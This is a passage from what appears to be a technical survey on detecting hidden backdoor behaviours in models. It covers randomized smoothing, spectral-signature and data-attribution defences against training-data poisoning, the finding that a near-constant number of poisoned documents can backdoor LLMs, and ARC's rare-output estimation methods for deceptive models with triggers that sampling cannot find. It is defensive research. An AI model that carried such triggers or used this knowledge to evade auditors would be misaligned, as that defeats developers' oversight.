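A general tree is a weighted sum of many such products. Kalai and Teng subtract each bit's mean and show that, after the random shift, if a product of several bits has a large weight, the product of any subset of them very probably does too. The algorithm can therefore start from single bits and add one bit at a time to each set whose product has a large weight.

*Learning and smoothed analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) extended the method to formulas that are an OR of ANDs. Learners usually handle these formulas by boosting, which trains a weak predictor and then repeatedly trains another to correct the remaining mistakes. Boosting fails here because the guarantee requires a learning task fixed before the frequencies are shifted. The first predictor depends on the shifted frequencies, so the second task does too. Kalai and colleagues instead proved that the large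 weights alone determine the formula well enough. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that practical methods for building decision trees have no such guarantee.

### From learning to detection

Christiano and colleagues showed that when functions can be learned efficiently, random triggers can be detected efficiently at runtime by relearning the model repeatedly and taking a vote among the results. The argument should also apply when frequencies shift, as long as the attacker commits to the original function before the shift, even if the attacker chooses the altered function afterwards.

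But the shift doesn't make the trigger much easier to find. Suppose the hidden behavior appears when 30 particular bits are all 1. If the bits are fair coin flips, this happens on about one input in a billion. Raising all 30 probabilities to 0.51 makes it only 1.8 times as common, so random sampling is still impractical as a test.

The assumed order, in which the function is chosen before the distribution, is also wrong for a trained model. Kalai and colleagues argue that whoever chooses the function and whoever chooses the distribution are unlikely to coordinate precisely. But gradient descent fits the function to the training data, so the function depends on a distribution that came first. A defender could partly restore the assumed order by collecting new inputs after training, provided that their frequencies had changed for unrelated reasons.

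Text is a worse fit because it is nothing like a product distribution. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an email represented by one bit for each word in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had 10,000 words and each bit were an independent fair coin flip, about 95% of emails would contain between 49% and 51% of the vocabulary. Real emails vary greatly in length, and a long one is more likely to contain any given word, so the bits are correlated.

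Kalai and colleagues can handle a simple version of this dependence, in which each email has its own randomly drawn number p and includes each word independently with probability p. They learn trees of logarithmic depth from such data. A higher p tends to make an email longer, so the model accounts for dependence due to length. But it leaves out grammar, topic and the preceding sentences, which also restrict which word comes next.

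Kalai and Teng left open a more general version, in which the inputs come from any distribution and each bit is then flipped with a small random probability. For text, this would be like adding random typing errors. A solution would apply to more realistic data, but ordinary text doesn't contain independent errors at every position. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a passage could also survive such errors.

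### Noise added by the user

A user who adds random noise to each input doesn't have to assume that the inputs already contain noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses added noise to turn an image classifier f into a more stable classifier g. The user makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. The output of g is the class that f returns most often.

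Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ^(−1)(p_A) − Φ^(−1)(p_B))

of the original. Here Φ^(−1)(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could switch one value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by about 3% each.

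The worst case in the proof is the classifier that would lose the top class fastest as the image moves. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Moving the image a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies r/σ standard deviations toward the boundary. In the two-class case, the top class keeps its majority until r reaches σ·Φ^(−1)(p_A), which equals R. With every other classifier that has the same p_A, the top class keeps its majority for at least that distance.

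The theorem makes no assumption about what is inside f, so it holds even if an attacker built f. But the certificate is useful only if f's answer mostly stays the same under noise. Otherwise p_A is close to p_B, so R is close to zero.

Meeting this requirement reduces accuracy in practice. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5, but for only 12% against changes of length 3. Certifying against the longer changes required more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

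Such a certificate can protect against a hidden behavior with a small trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a faint mark to an image and the user computes R for the marked version. If the mark is smaller than R, the clean original lies within the certified distance, so g must give both images the same answer, and the user doesn't need to see the original. Christiano and colleagues note that Goldwasser and colleagues used a similar idea to repair backdoored models at runtime, under a smoothness assumption about the model.

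This guarantee doesn't cover large triggers. A hat in a photograph changes too many pixels, and a date or topic in a text isn't a small change in any useful sense. Gaussian noise also can't be added directly to words. A user could replace words at random instead, but a single replacement, such as "now" for "not", may change the correct answer as well as the model's.

### What random noise fails to find

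Adding random noise to inputs is a poor way to search for misbehavior near ordinary inputs. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random changes to images with changes that an attack algorithm had optimized. For each image, they recorded the smallest optimized change that altered the classification, then tried 2,000 random changes of up to several times that size.

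Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, learned to tell two classes apart. The optimized attack typically worked on about 90% of the test images. Random changes up to five times as long succeeded at least once on only 2.6% of the images where the attack worked. With changes up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%. For two networks trained on the larger ImageNet photographs, the attack worked on 94% and 97% of images, and random changes up to ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% and 1.4% of those.

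The geometry of high dimensions explains much of this gap. Suppose an image with n pixel values lies at distance t from a flat boundary, and we move it a distance s in a random direction. The movement toward the boundary is typically only about s/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with s = 5t the typical movement is 0.09t, and crossing the boundary takes a fluctuation of about 11 standard deviations. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a random change of length up to s, the probability of crossing is at most

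½(1 − t²/s²)^(n/2),

which is about 3 × 10^(−28) in this example. Their measured success rates are far higher, so the flat boundary is a crude model of a real network, but random noise still missed most of the failures that the attack found.

This effect requires images to lie some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analyzed a model in which typical points lie almost on the boundary, and found that the success rate of random noise doesn't fall to zero as the dimension grows. A margin between the data and the boundary is normally a sign of a good classifier, but it also makes failures hard to find by random testing.

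Sutton and colleagues conclude that certifying robustness with random noise would take exponentially many samples. That is a fair objection to certifying the original classifier f, but randomized smoothing certifies g instead, and when the noise is too weak, the certificate is small but still correct. In the CIFAR-10 example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09t per pixel value. If f gave the same answer on all 2,000 noisy copies, the user could claim with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9985, which certifies a radius of only about 0.27t. Certifying a radius near t would require a standard deviation comparable to t, so f would have to keep working under noise with a total length of about 55t.

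### Mostly clean training data

If a hidden behavior came from corrupted training examples, a developer might find those examples, remove them and retrain. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, usually assumes that an adversary chooses a fraction α of the examples and that the rest are random draws from some distribution. Unlike a monotone adversary, this adversary can add misleading evidence.

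*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for the effect of corrupted examples on the variance of the data. If a fraction α of the examples is corrupted, and their average lies at a distance Δ from the clean average, they add α(1 − α)Δ² to the variance in the direction of the shift. For data with a variance of 1 in every direction, shifting 1% of the examples by 10 adds about 1, which doubles the variance in that direction. Shifting one example in a million by the same distance adds only 0.0001. Even with a million examples, an estimate of the variance has a random error of about 0.0014, which would hide the shift.

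A single example shifted by ten standard deviations is obvious if the direction of the shift is known, but hardly stands out otherwise. In 1,000 dimensions, an ordinary example is typically about 31.6 standard deviations from the average, and the shifted one about 33.2. A detector that doesn't know the direction needs enough corrupted examples with the same shift to reveal it.

Tran and colleagues proved that the direction of greatest variance separates the two groups well if each group has a variance of at most 1 in every direction and Δ is at least √(6/α). This threshold is about 24 when 1% of the data is corrupted and about 2,450 when one example in a million is.

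To use this on a neural network, Tran and colleagues first train it on all the data, including the corrupted examples. For each class, they record the network's internal representation of every training image and find the direction in which these representations vary most. They remove the images whose representations lie farthest out in that direction and retrain from scratch. The developer must supply an upper bound on the number of corrupted images.

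They tested the method on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. They took 250 or 500 images from another class, put a small mark on each, and added them to a target class with that class's label. Networks trained on this data put most marked test images in the wrong class. In most cases the method removed all or nearly all of the corrupted images, though in the worst case 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the error rate on marked images was within two percentage points of the rate for a network trained only on clean data.

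The same calculation on raw pixels failed, because ordinary images vary too much for the mark to show. Training amplifies the mark because it strongly predicts the label, so the trained network's representations separate marked images from clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code. Corrupting 1% of these models' training data was enough for the tested attacks to succeed every time.

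### Planted and natural features

The statistical model requires some difference between clean and corrupted examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that there may be none. They pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier tended to classify images of other things as cats if they contained a hat. The altered images were plausible and their labels were correct, so a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could have looked much the same.

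Natural features can act as triggers too. Even when nobody has tampered with the training data, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a classifier label the whole image "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted feature from a natural one without assuming something about the structure of the data or the attack.

Existing defenses make such assumptions, sometimes without stating them. Spectral signatures work only if the network represents corrupted examples differently from clean ones, and an attacker who knows this can train the network to represent them similarly. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of the hats. Another method assumes that corrupted examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but an attacker can use correctly labeled examples that do help.

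Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on such examples. A successful trigger should be strong by this measure, because it controls the trained model's output but would have no effect on a model trained without it. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have reason to find it first.

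To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of the images. They used these networks to estimate how each training image affects the output on every other image, then searched for a group of images that strongly support one another. The defender chooses the subsets at random, so this part of the method requires no assumption about how the data arose.

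In seven of eight experiments, the strength estimates separated corrupted from clean images almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The eighth scored 0.61 because the dataset contained so many corrupted images that half of them already had the full effect, so adding one more made no difference. With subsets of 30%, the score rose to 0.99.

Removing the most suspicious images and retraining worked well against all eight attacks. In one of them, the original network classified 20% of triggered images correctly. Spectral signatures raised this to 31%, and the new method raised it to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by one to four percentage points, partly because the method removes a fixed share of the images even if some of them are clean.

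Treating planted and natural features alike suits the search for hidden behavior, where the misbehavior matters more than whether someone planted it. But many strong features are harmless. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which one more training image quickly improves accuracy. A person would still have to decide which strong features are dangerous. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model is also infeasible.

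### A vanishing fraction of corrupted data

Results on language models undermine the assumption that the corrupted fraction is large enough to leave a statistical trace. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a near-constant number of corrupted documents can create a hidden behavior, whatever the model's size. Larger models usually train on more data, so the fraction α can shrink toward zero without weakening the behavior. If the training set grows a hundredfold while the number of corrupted documents stays the same, the shift that Tran and colleagues' theorem requires grows tenfold.

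A guarantee that tolerates a fixed number of corrupted examples would suit this situation better than one that tolerates a fixed fraction. Some defenses provide such a guarantee by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers, so a few corrupted examples can affect only a few of the models. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, these defenses lose a lot of accuracy and can certify protection only against very small numbers of corrupted examples. They lose accuracy because each model is trained on only part of the data, and accuracy depends on many features that occur in just a few training examples.

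Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden behavior that the corrupted data barely produces alone. Like a monotone adversary's deletions, this change seems helpful but can make matters worse. If a developer trains a small model on a suspicious batch of data and sees no misbehavior, the batch may still be unsafe to mix with the rest, and diluting it with clean examples is not a reliable remedy. The strength estimates of Khaddaj and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they come from models trained on random samples of the whole dataset, including the clean examples.

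For unintended misbehavior, α may be exactly zero. Nobody corrupted the photographs from which classifiers learned to react to tennis balls, so a perfect detector of corrupted examples would remove nothing, and retraining would produce the same behavior.

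## Estimating rare outputs when the weights are random

A hidden behavior that didn't come from corrupted data is still in the weights, so an auditor could in principle calculate the misbehavior rate ε from them without finding a trigger. An exact calculation is usually intractable for arbitrary weights. If the weights are random, an approximate calculation can take little compute, because most of the interactions that make the exact one so long are small and largely cancel out. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have developed estimates of this kind and compared them with sampling.

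### The presumption of independence

The starting point is a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Someone who knows the averages of two quantities X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, should estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y].

For events, this means multiplying the probabilities. The estimate is provisional, and anyone who finds a connection between X and Y should revise it.

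Mathematicians use this rule to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number below a million is prime with a probability of about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 1 in 13.8. If x and x + 2 were prime independently, there would be about 5,200 pairs below a million. The true number is 8,169. The estimate is too low partly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Accounting for all the known connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime raises the estimate by about 30%. Most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are more often prime.

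The rule fails badly for primes that differ by 1. It predicts about as many of these pairs as it does twin primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in these arguments account for chance variation but not for the possibility that a connection was overlooked. The rule always gives an answer that may be wrong, unlike a refutation algorithm, whose certificates are always correct but often useless.

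Taking another valid consideration into account can make an estimate worse. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no general procedure that had all the properties they wanted, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors.

The rule can work even when searching for a trigger is infeasible. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with SHA-256, a public function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the function's output for its input begins with 100 zeros. Finding such an input would take about 2^100 attempts. But an auditor who recognizes the function in the weights can treat its output bits as independent coin flips, which gives an ε of 2^(−100), or about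 10^(−30).

### Three rare conditions

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman and colleagues at ARC, shows how much the rule can save. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three independent conditions all hold, each on one input in a million. Then ε is 10^(−18), and an auditor would have to sample about 10^18 inputs to expect a single failure. If the auditor can identify the three conditions inside the model, they can estimate how often each one holds and multiply the three frequencies. About 3 million inputs are enough for a rough estimate, because each condition should come up about three times. With 300 million inputs, the typical error would be about 10%.

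Estimating ε from so few inputs works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, ε would be one in a million, and the 3 million inputs would include about three failures. A weaker dependence is harder to notice. If ε were 10^(−9), the inputs would probably include no failures, even though the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. The auditor therefore needs a reason beyond the counts to think the conditions are independent.

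Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* applies the idea to a deceptive model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. An auditor may be unable to write a convincing news article from 2032. But suppose the model relies on three neurons, one of which checks the president's name. The auditor can randomize names and other details until each neuron sometimes fires. The auditor can then use the weights to work out what would happen if all three fired at once, and so detect the danger without an input that triggers it.

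The estimate applies only to the auditor's randomized articles. In real articles from 2032, all three details would be right, so all three neurons would fire together. The estimate is therefore useful as a warning sign and as a number to try to reduce in training, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail in use.

### Cumulant propagation

In the example, somebody has already found the three conditions. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have no such structure. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes a weighted sum of the values of all neurons in the previous layer, and a ReLU network replaces negative sums with zero. In the networks they studied, every layer has n neurons, and every weight is an independent Gaussian number with variance 2/n.

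The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over Gaussian inputs. The algorithm uses the network's actual weights and never runs it. The randomness of the weights matters only for the guarantee that the estimate is accurate on average over networks drawn this way.

The algorithm describes each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the neurons' values, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. The covariance is exactly what the presumption of independence leaves out, since

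E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that their means and covariances don't account for, and higher orders follow the same pattern. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant of third order or higher is zero.

For example, let X and Y be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Each has mean zero and any two are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. An algorithm that tracked only means and covariances would put the chance that all three are +1 at 1/8, when it is actually 1/4.

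Tracking means and covariances is nevertheless enough for a good first estimate in a wide random network. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with one another.
2. It passes these numbers through the first weight matrix W. A list of means μ becomes Wμ, and a table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. It treats each neuron's weighted sum as Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of the neuron's output. For a sum with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
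4. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies the covariance of their sums by the probability that the first neuron is active and by the probability that the second is active. This gives the approximate covariance of their outputs.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, applies the last weight matrix, and returns the means.

Step 3 drops every cumulant of third or higher order. Step 4 also drops terms that contain the square or a higher power of the covariance between two neurons.

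Random weights make the dropped terms small. Each sum combines n contributions with independent random weights, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. At width 256, the covariance between two different neurons' sums is typically of order 1/16, so its square is of order 1/256. Third-order cumulants among different neurons are typically of order 1/256, and fourth-order cumulants are typically of order 1/4,096.

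The third-order cumulants stay small from layer to layer because the weights have random signs. Each third-order cumulant of the sums in one layer combines about 17 million third-order cumulants from the layer before. These contributions mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 4,000 times the size of a single contribution, compared with about 17 million times if they all had the same sign.

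A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm can't approximate it in the same way. Step 3 therefore calculates each neuron's variance separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

### The comparison with sampling

A more accurate version tracks cumulants up to some order K. For a fixed number of layers, its mean squared error is of order 1/n^K and its running time is of order n^(K+1). When K is at least 3, Wu and colleagues can compress the largest table of cumulants, which reduces the time to about n^K.

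Let δ be the error we will tolerate. Sampling needs about 1/δ² inputs, and running the network on each takes about n² steps, so the total time is of order n²/δ². The compressed algorithm takes time of order n/δ², which is less by a factor of n. The theorem requires δ to be at most about 1/n and at least some fixed power of 1/n. Its proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect it can be extended to ReLU.

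The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a factor of 1,000, but with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The algorithm's error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling.

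These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The code is not optimized, and measured by the clock it is often slower than sampling.

For the rare-event test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so each neuron in that layer outputs 1 if its sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its sum exceeds 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs does worse than always estimating zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower, but eventually did little better than estimating zero.

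Third-order cumulants contributed much of this accuracy. A simpler method, which estimated the mean and variance of each sum by sampling and assumed a Gaussian tail, did clearly worse. Small departures from a Gaussian matter far more in the tail than in the middle. For example, a skewness of 0.05 lowers the probability that a variable exceeds its mean from 50% to about 49.7%, but roughly doubles the probability that it exceeds its mean by five standard deviations.

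The rare events in this test occur when many small contributions happen to add up. A random network has no separate mechanism that produces them, so in one important respect the test is easier than finding a hidden behavior.

### Tests on small trained transformers

ARC had earlier tried to estimate how often trained language models produce rare outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as most likely to come next.

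The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Within each distribution, the text at each position was drawn independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

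Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, it is given 1/1,000 of the weight. One method adjusted the probabilities at each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could favor combinations of tokens.

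The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal values. The simpler one recorded how far the target token's score fell below the highest score on each input and fitted a roughly Gaussian curve to these gaps. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It applied the presumption of independence to these parts and combined every first part with every second part. This produced about 4 billion synthetic states from 65,000 real ones, and a sorting trick avoided checking them one by one.

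Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which is roughly what plain sampling does at these probabilities. The importance sampling method that adjusts each position separately worked better on smaller models, while the one that uses a random walk worked better on larger models, where ARC thinks combinations of tokens matter more.

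On trained networks, the methods that searched for examples performed best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other methods because importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the rare output, which it would fail to do for a trigger like the SHA-256 one. Training a model on the inputs that importance sampling finds is also essentially ordinary adversarial training, so it offers little that developers don't already have.

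The setting was deliberately simple. Tokens in real text aren't independent, and a developer worried about a specific token could block it. The behaviors that matter usually involve long outputs or many actions.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use small tests to forecast behavior over larger numbers of queries. They assume that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern, but assume nothing about the weights. They convert each query's probability p of producing the bad behavior to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

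Extreme-value theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. In that case, the share of queries that score above a level s shrinks exponentially as s rises, so for large s

ln(share of queries above s) ≈ a·s + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. In terms of p, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the riskiest query by a constant factor.

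Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has −ln p = 16, so p is about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has −ln p = 8, so p is about 1 in 3,000. The pattern predicts that −ln p will halve again to 4 for 10,000 queries (p of about 2%) and to 2 for 100,000 (about 14%). A behavior that was practically impossible to elicit in the small test would be fairly easy to elicit with the riskiest query in a large deployment.

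Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

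The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which is plausible as long as the same process produces both the moderately risky queries and the very risky ones.

A separate mechanism, such as a rare trigger, would break the pattern without showing up in the ten highest scores. If one query in 10 million contains the trigger, the forecast could be excellent up to a million queries and then fail at 10 million. Extreme-value theory doesn't rule this out, because it describes very large samples, and here samples are large enough only when they regularly include the trigger.

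ARC rules out this kind of extrapolation in a mechanistic estimate, which, according to a 2026 status report by one of its researchers, must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. The report makes an exception for the inputs. An auditor can safely learn about the world's data by sampling because nothing has optimized that data to fool us, whereas training has optimized the model's weights to look good to us, perhaps deceptively.

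### Why trained networks are harder

In a random network, the terms that the algorithm drops are small because the contributions to them tend to cancel. Training adjusts the weights together, so it can make the contributions to a high-order cumulant add up instead.

Suppose training produces a neuron that fires only when three others are all on, and each of those three is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The neuron adds their values, which are each 0 or 1, and fires when the sum exceeds 2.5. This happens with probability one in a million. But an algorithm that tracked only means and covariances would model the sum as Gaussian with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.17. The threshold is more than 14 standard deviations above that mean, so the algorithm would estimate the probability of firing as about 10^(−46).

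The presumption of independence gives the exact answer here if the auditor applies it to the three neurons and multiplies their probabilities. The error comes from treating a sum of three large contributions as a sum of hundreds of small ones. That treatment would be accurate in a wide random network, because no three weights dominate the rest.

Tracking higher orders helps only if the algorithm tracks the right cumulants. If a behavior depends on a joint pattern in ten neurons that doesn't show up in any nine of them, only a tenth-order cumulant reveals it. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10^17 sets of ten, too many for the algorithm to check. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that training can make specific high-order terms important and that the current method would miss them. ARC hopes that some mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, given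 enough information about the structure that training produced, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Even light training may make the algorithm's estimates less reliable. Because the estimates are differentiable, Wu and colleagues could use them in place of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have worsened as the weights moved away from their random starting values. Another possible reason is that the mechanistic estimate has a consistent bias, whereas the random errors in estimates from samples tend to average out over many training steps.

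### Small probabilities and estimation error

Where the algorithm's guarantee holds, it limits only the absolute error. An error of one in a million is excellent when estimating an average output, but with that error an auditor couldn't tell an ε of one in 10 million from zero. The rare-event experiments went further than the theorem guarantees, but eventually their estimates were hardly better than guessing zero. If a developer trained a model to reduce an estimate whose errors were larger than ε, most of the reduction could come from changes in the errors, and the hidden behavior might remain.

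Even a crude estimate of the misbehavior rate might distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, provided the auditor's inputs have a reasonable chance of triggering the deceptive model. A benign model is very unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so a deceptive model's rate could be many orders of magnitude higher.

Estimating the probability of rare outputs does not reveal some triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a prime factor of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors are not publicly known. A random number of the right length has about a 10^(−308) chance of being one of the two factors, so even a tiny error in estimating how often the model misbehaves on random numbers would hide the behavior. But once somebody publishes the factors, anyone can trigger it.

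Hilton suggests in *Low probability estimation* that an auditor could define the inputs by a property, even if nobody can produce an example. For this trigger, the auditor would estimate how often the model misbehaves on inputs that contain two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. That rate is close to 1, so estimation error would no longer hide it. However, the auditor would have to think of that property first, and the method would have to work on inputs that nobody can sample.

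## An arbitrary training procedure with a random seed

According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an estimator for random networks needs only the weights, because random weights contain no structure to explain. Training creates structure, so an estimator for trained networks will probably need an explanation of that structure as a second input. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about what estimators can achieve with such explanations. In one version of the conjecture, an adversary chooses the training procedure, and only the seed and the auditor's question are random.

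### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* begins with a version that fails. In this version, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about the same size as the weights or smaller. Given both, the estimator must meet three conditions for every number m.

1. It takes about as long as running the network on m inputs.
2. The squared error of its estimate of the average output is at most V/m, where V is the variance of the output over random inputs.
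3. It is mechanistic.

The average of m random samples has an expected squared error of V/m, so the first two conditions require the estimator to match the accuracy of sampling using the same amount of compute.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n for n-bit inputs, because the explanation gives no reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and with that explanation the estimator may return 1.

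The conjecture rests on the idea that large surprises have causes. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator needs to be given the cause. Parts of the circuit might share an input. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives 1/16. Or it might be that only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, because the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time to check only half of them, it does little better than sampling, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

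This first version fails because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixes this by giving the network two inputs, a question c and an ordinary input x. The estimator must predict the average output over x for a randomly drawn c, and the error bound applies to the average over all questions. There are about 10^30 possible 100-bit questions, so no explanation the size of a network could list all the answers.

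ARC doesn't require the estimator to be accurate on every question, because a question could itself be a computer program that the network runs on x. Since the explanation can't depend on the question, the estimator would have to analyze the worst possible program without help.

As with ARC's guarantee for random networks, matching sampling would not be enough to find rare misbehavior, because an estimator that always returned zero would meet the bound when ε is well below 1/m. ARC also hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

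### Explaining a network while it trains

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version.

1. For every architecture, there is an estimator.
2. For every training procedure T, which turns a random seed into weights, there is an explaining procedure E. It turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than T.
3. For every m, the estimator is mechanistic and takes about as long as m runs of the network. Its squared error, averaged over random seeds and random questions, is at most the average of V/m.

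The seed fixes the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step, so E can follow the whole training run. ARC imagines E building up the explanation as T builds up the network. If E takes as long as T, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

In this semi-random model, an adversary chooses the architecture and the training procedure, and then the seed and the question are drawn at random. The procedure might be gradient descent, or a program written to hide something in the weights. The weights it produces can depend on the seed in any way, but not on the question.

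The random seed constrains the explainer more than the adversary. If T ignored its seed, it would always produce the same network. E may be tailored to T, so a suitable explanation of that network could be built into E. When the weights depend on the seed, E has to explain a network nobody has seen before. If T and E both have unlimited computing time, T can choose the worst possible weights and E the most helpful explanation, so the random seed no longer matters.

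The guarantee also holds only on average over seeds. If one seed in a million produced a deceptive model, the estimator could be badly wrong about every such model with little effect on the average.

### A search for an unlucky seed

*Competing with sampling* uses an unlucky seed to show how observing training helps E. Suppose T draws random weights a million times and keeps the network with the highest average output. If these averages vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.001, the selected network's average will be about 0.505. Nothing in its structure explains the extra 0.005, so an estimator given only the weights would return 0.5, as it would for an ordinary random network. Sampling could detect the difference with tens of thousands of inputs.

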